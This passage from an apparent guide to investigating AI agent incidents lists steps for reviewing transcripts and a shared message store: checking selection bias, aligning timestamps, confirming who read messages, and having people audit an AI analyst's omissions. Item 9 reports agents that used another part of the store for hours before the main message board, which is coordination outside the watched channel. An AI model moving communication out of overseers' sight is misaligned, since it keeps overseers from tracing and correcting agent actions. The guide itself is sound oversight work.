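4. **Find out who chose the transcripts and how.** A set chosen by searching for the suspected cause will tend to confirm it.
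5. **Trace a random sample from the shared place back to the transcripts.** This comes before any attempt at a narrative. If many entries have no matching action, the investigator needs more transcripts.
6. **Put everything on one clock, with a margin of error.** Two events closer together than that margin have no established order.
7. **Look for the reader of each important message as well as the writer.** A message in the store doesn't show that anyone acted on it, just as a saved edit to a claim doesn't show that the model received it.
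8. **Let AI search, and have people check what it passed over.** Reading only the passages an AI analyst selects can expose its false alarms but not its omissions. A person should also read some transcripts in which it found nothing.
9. **Search again outside the original dates and channels.** The agents in the July incident had used another part of the same store for about five hours before they set up the main message board.
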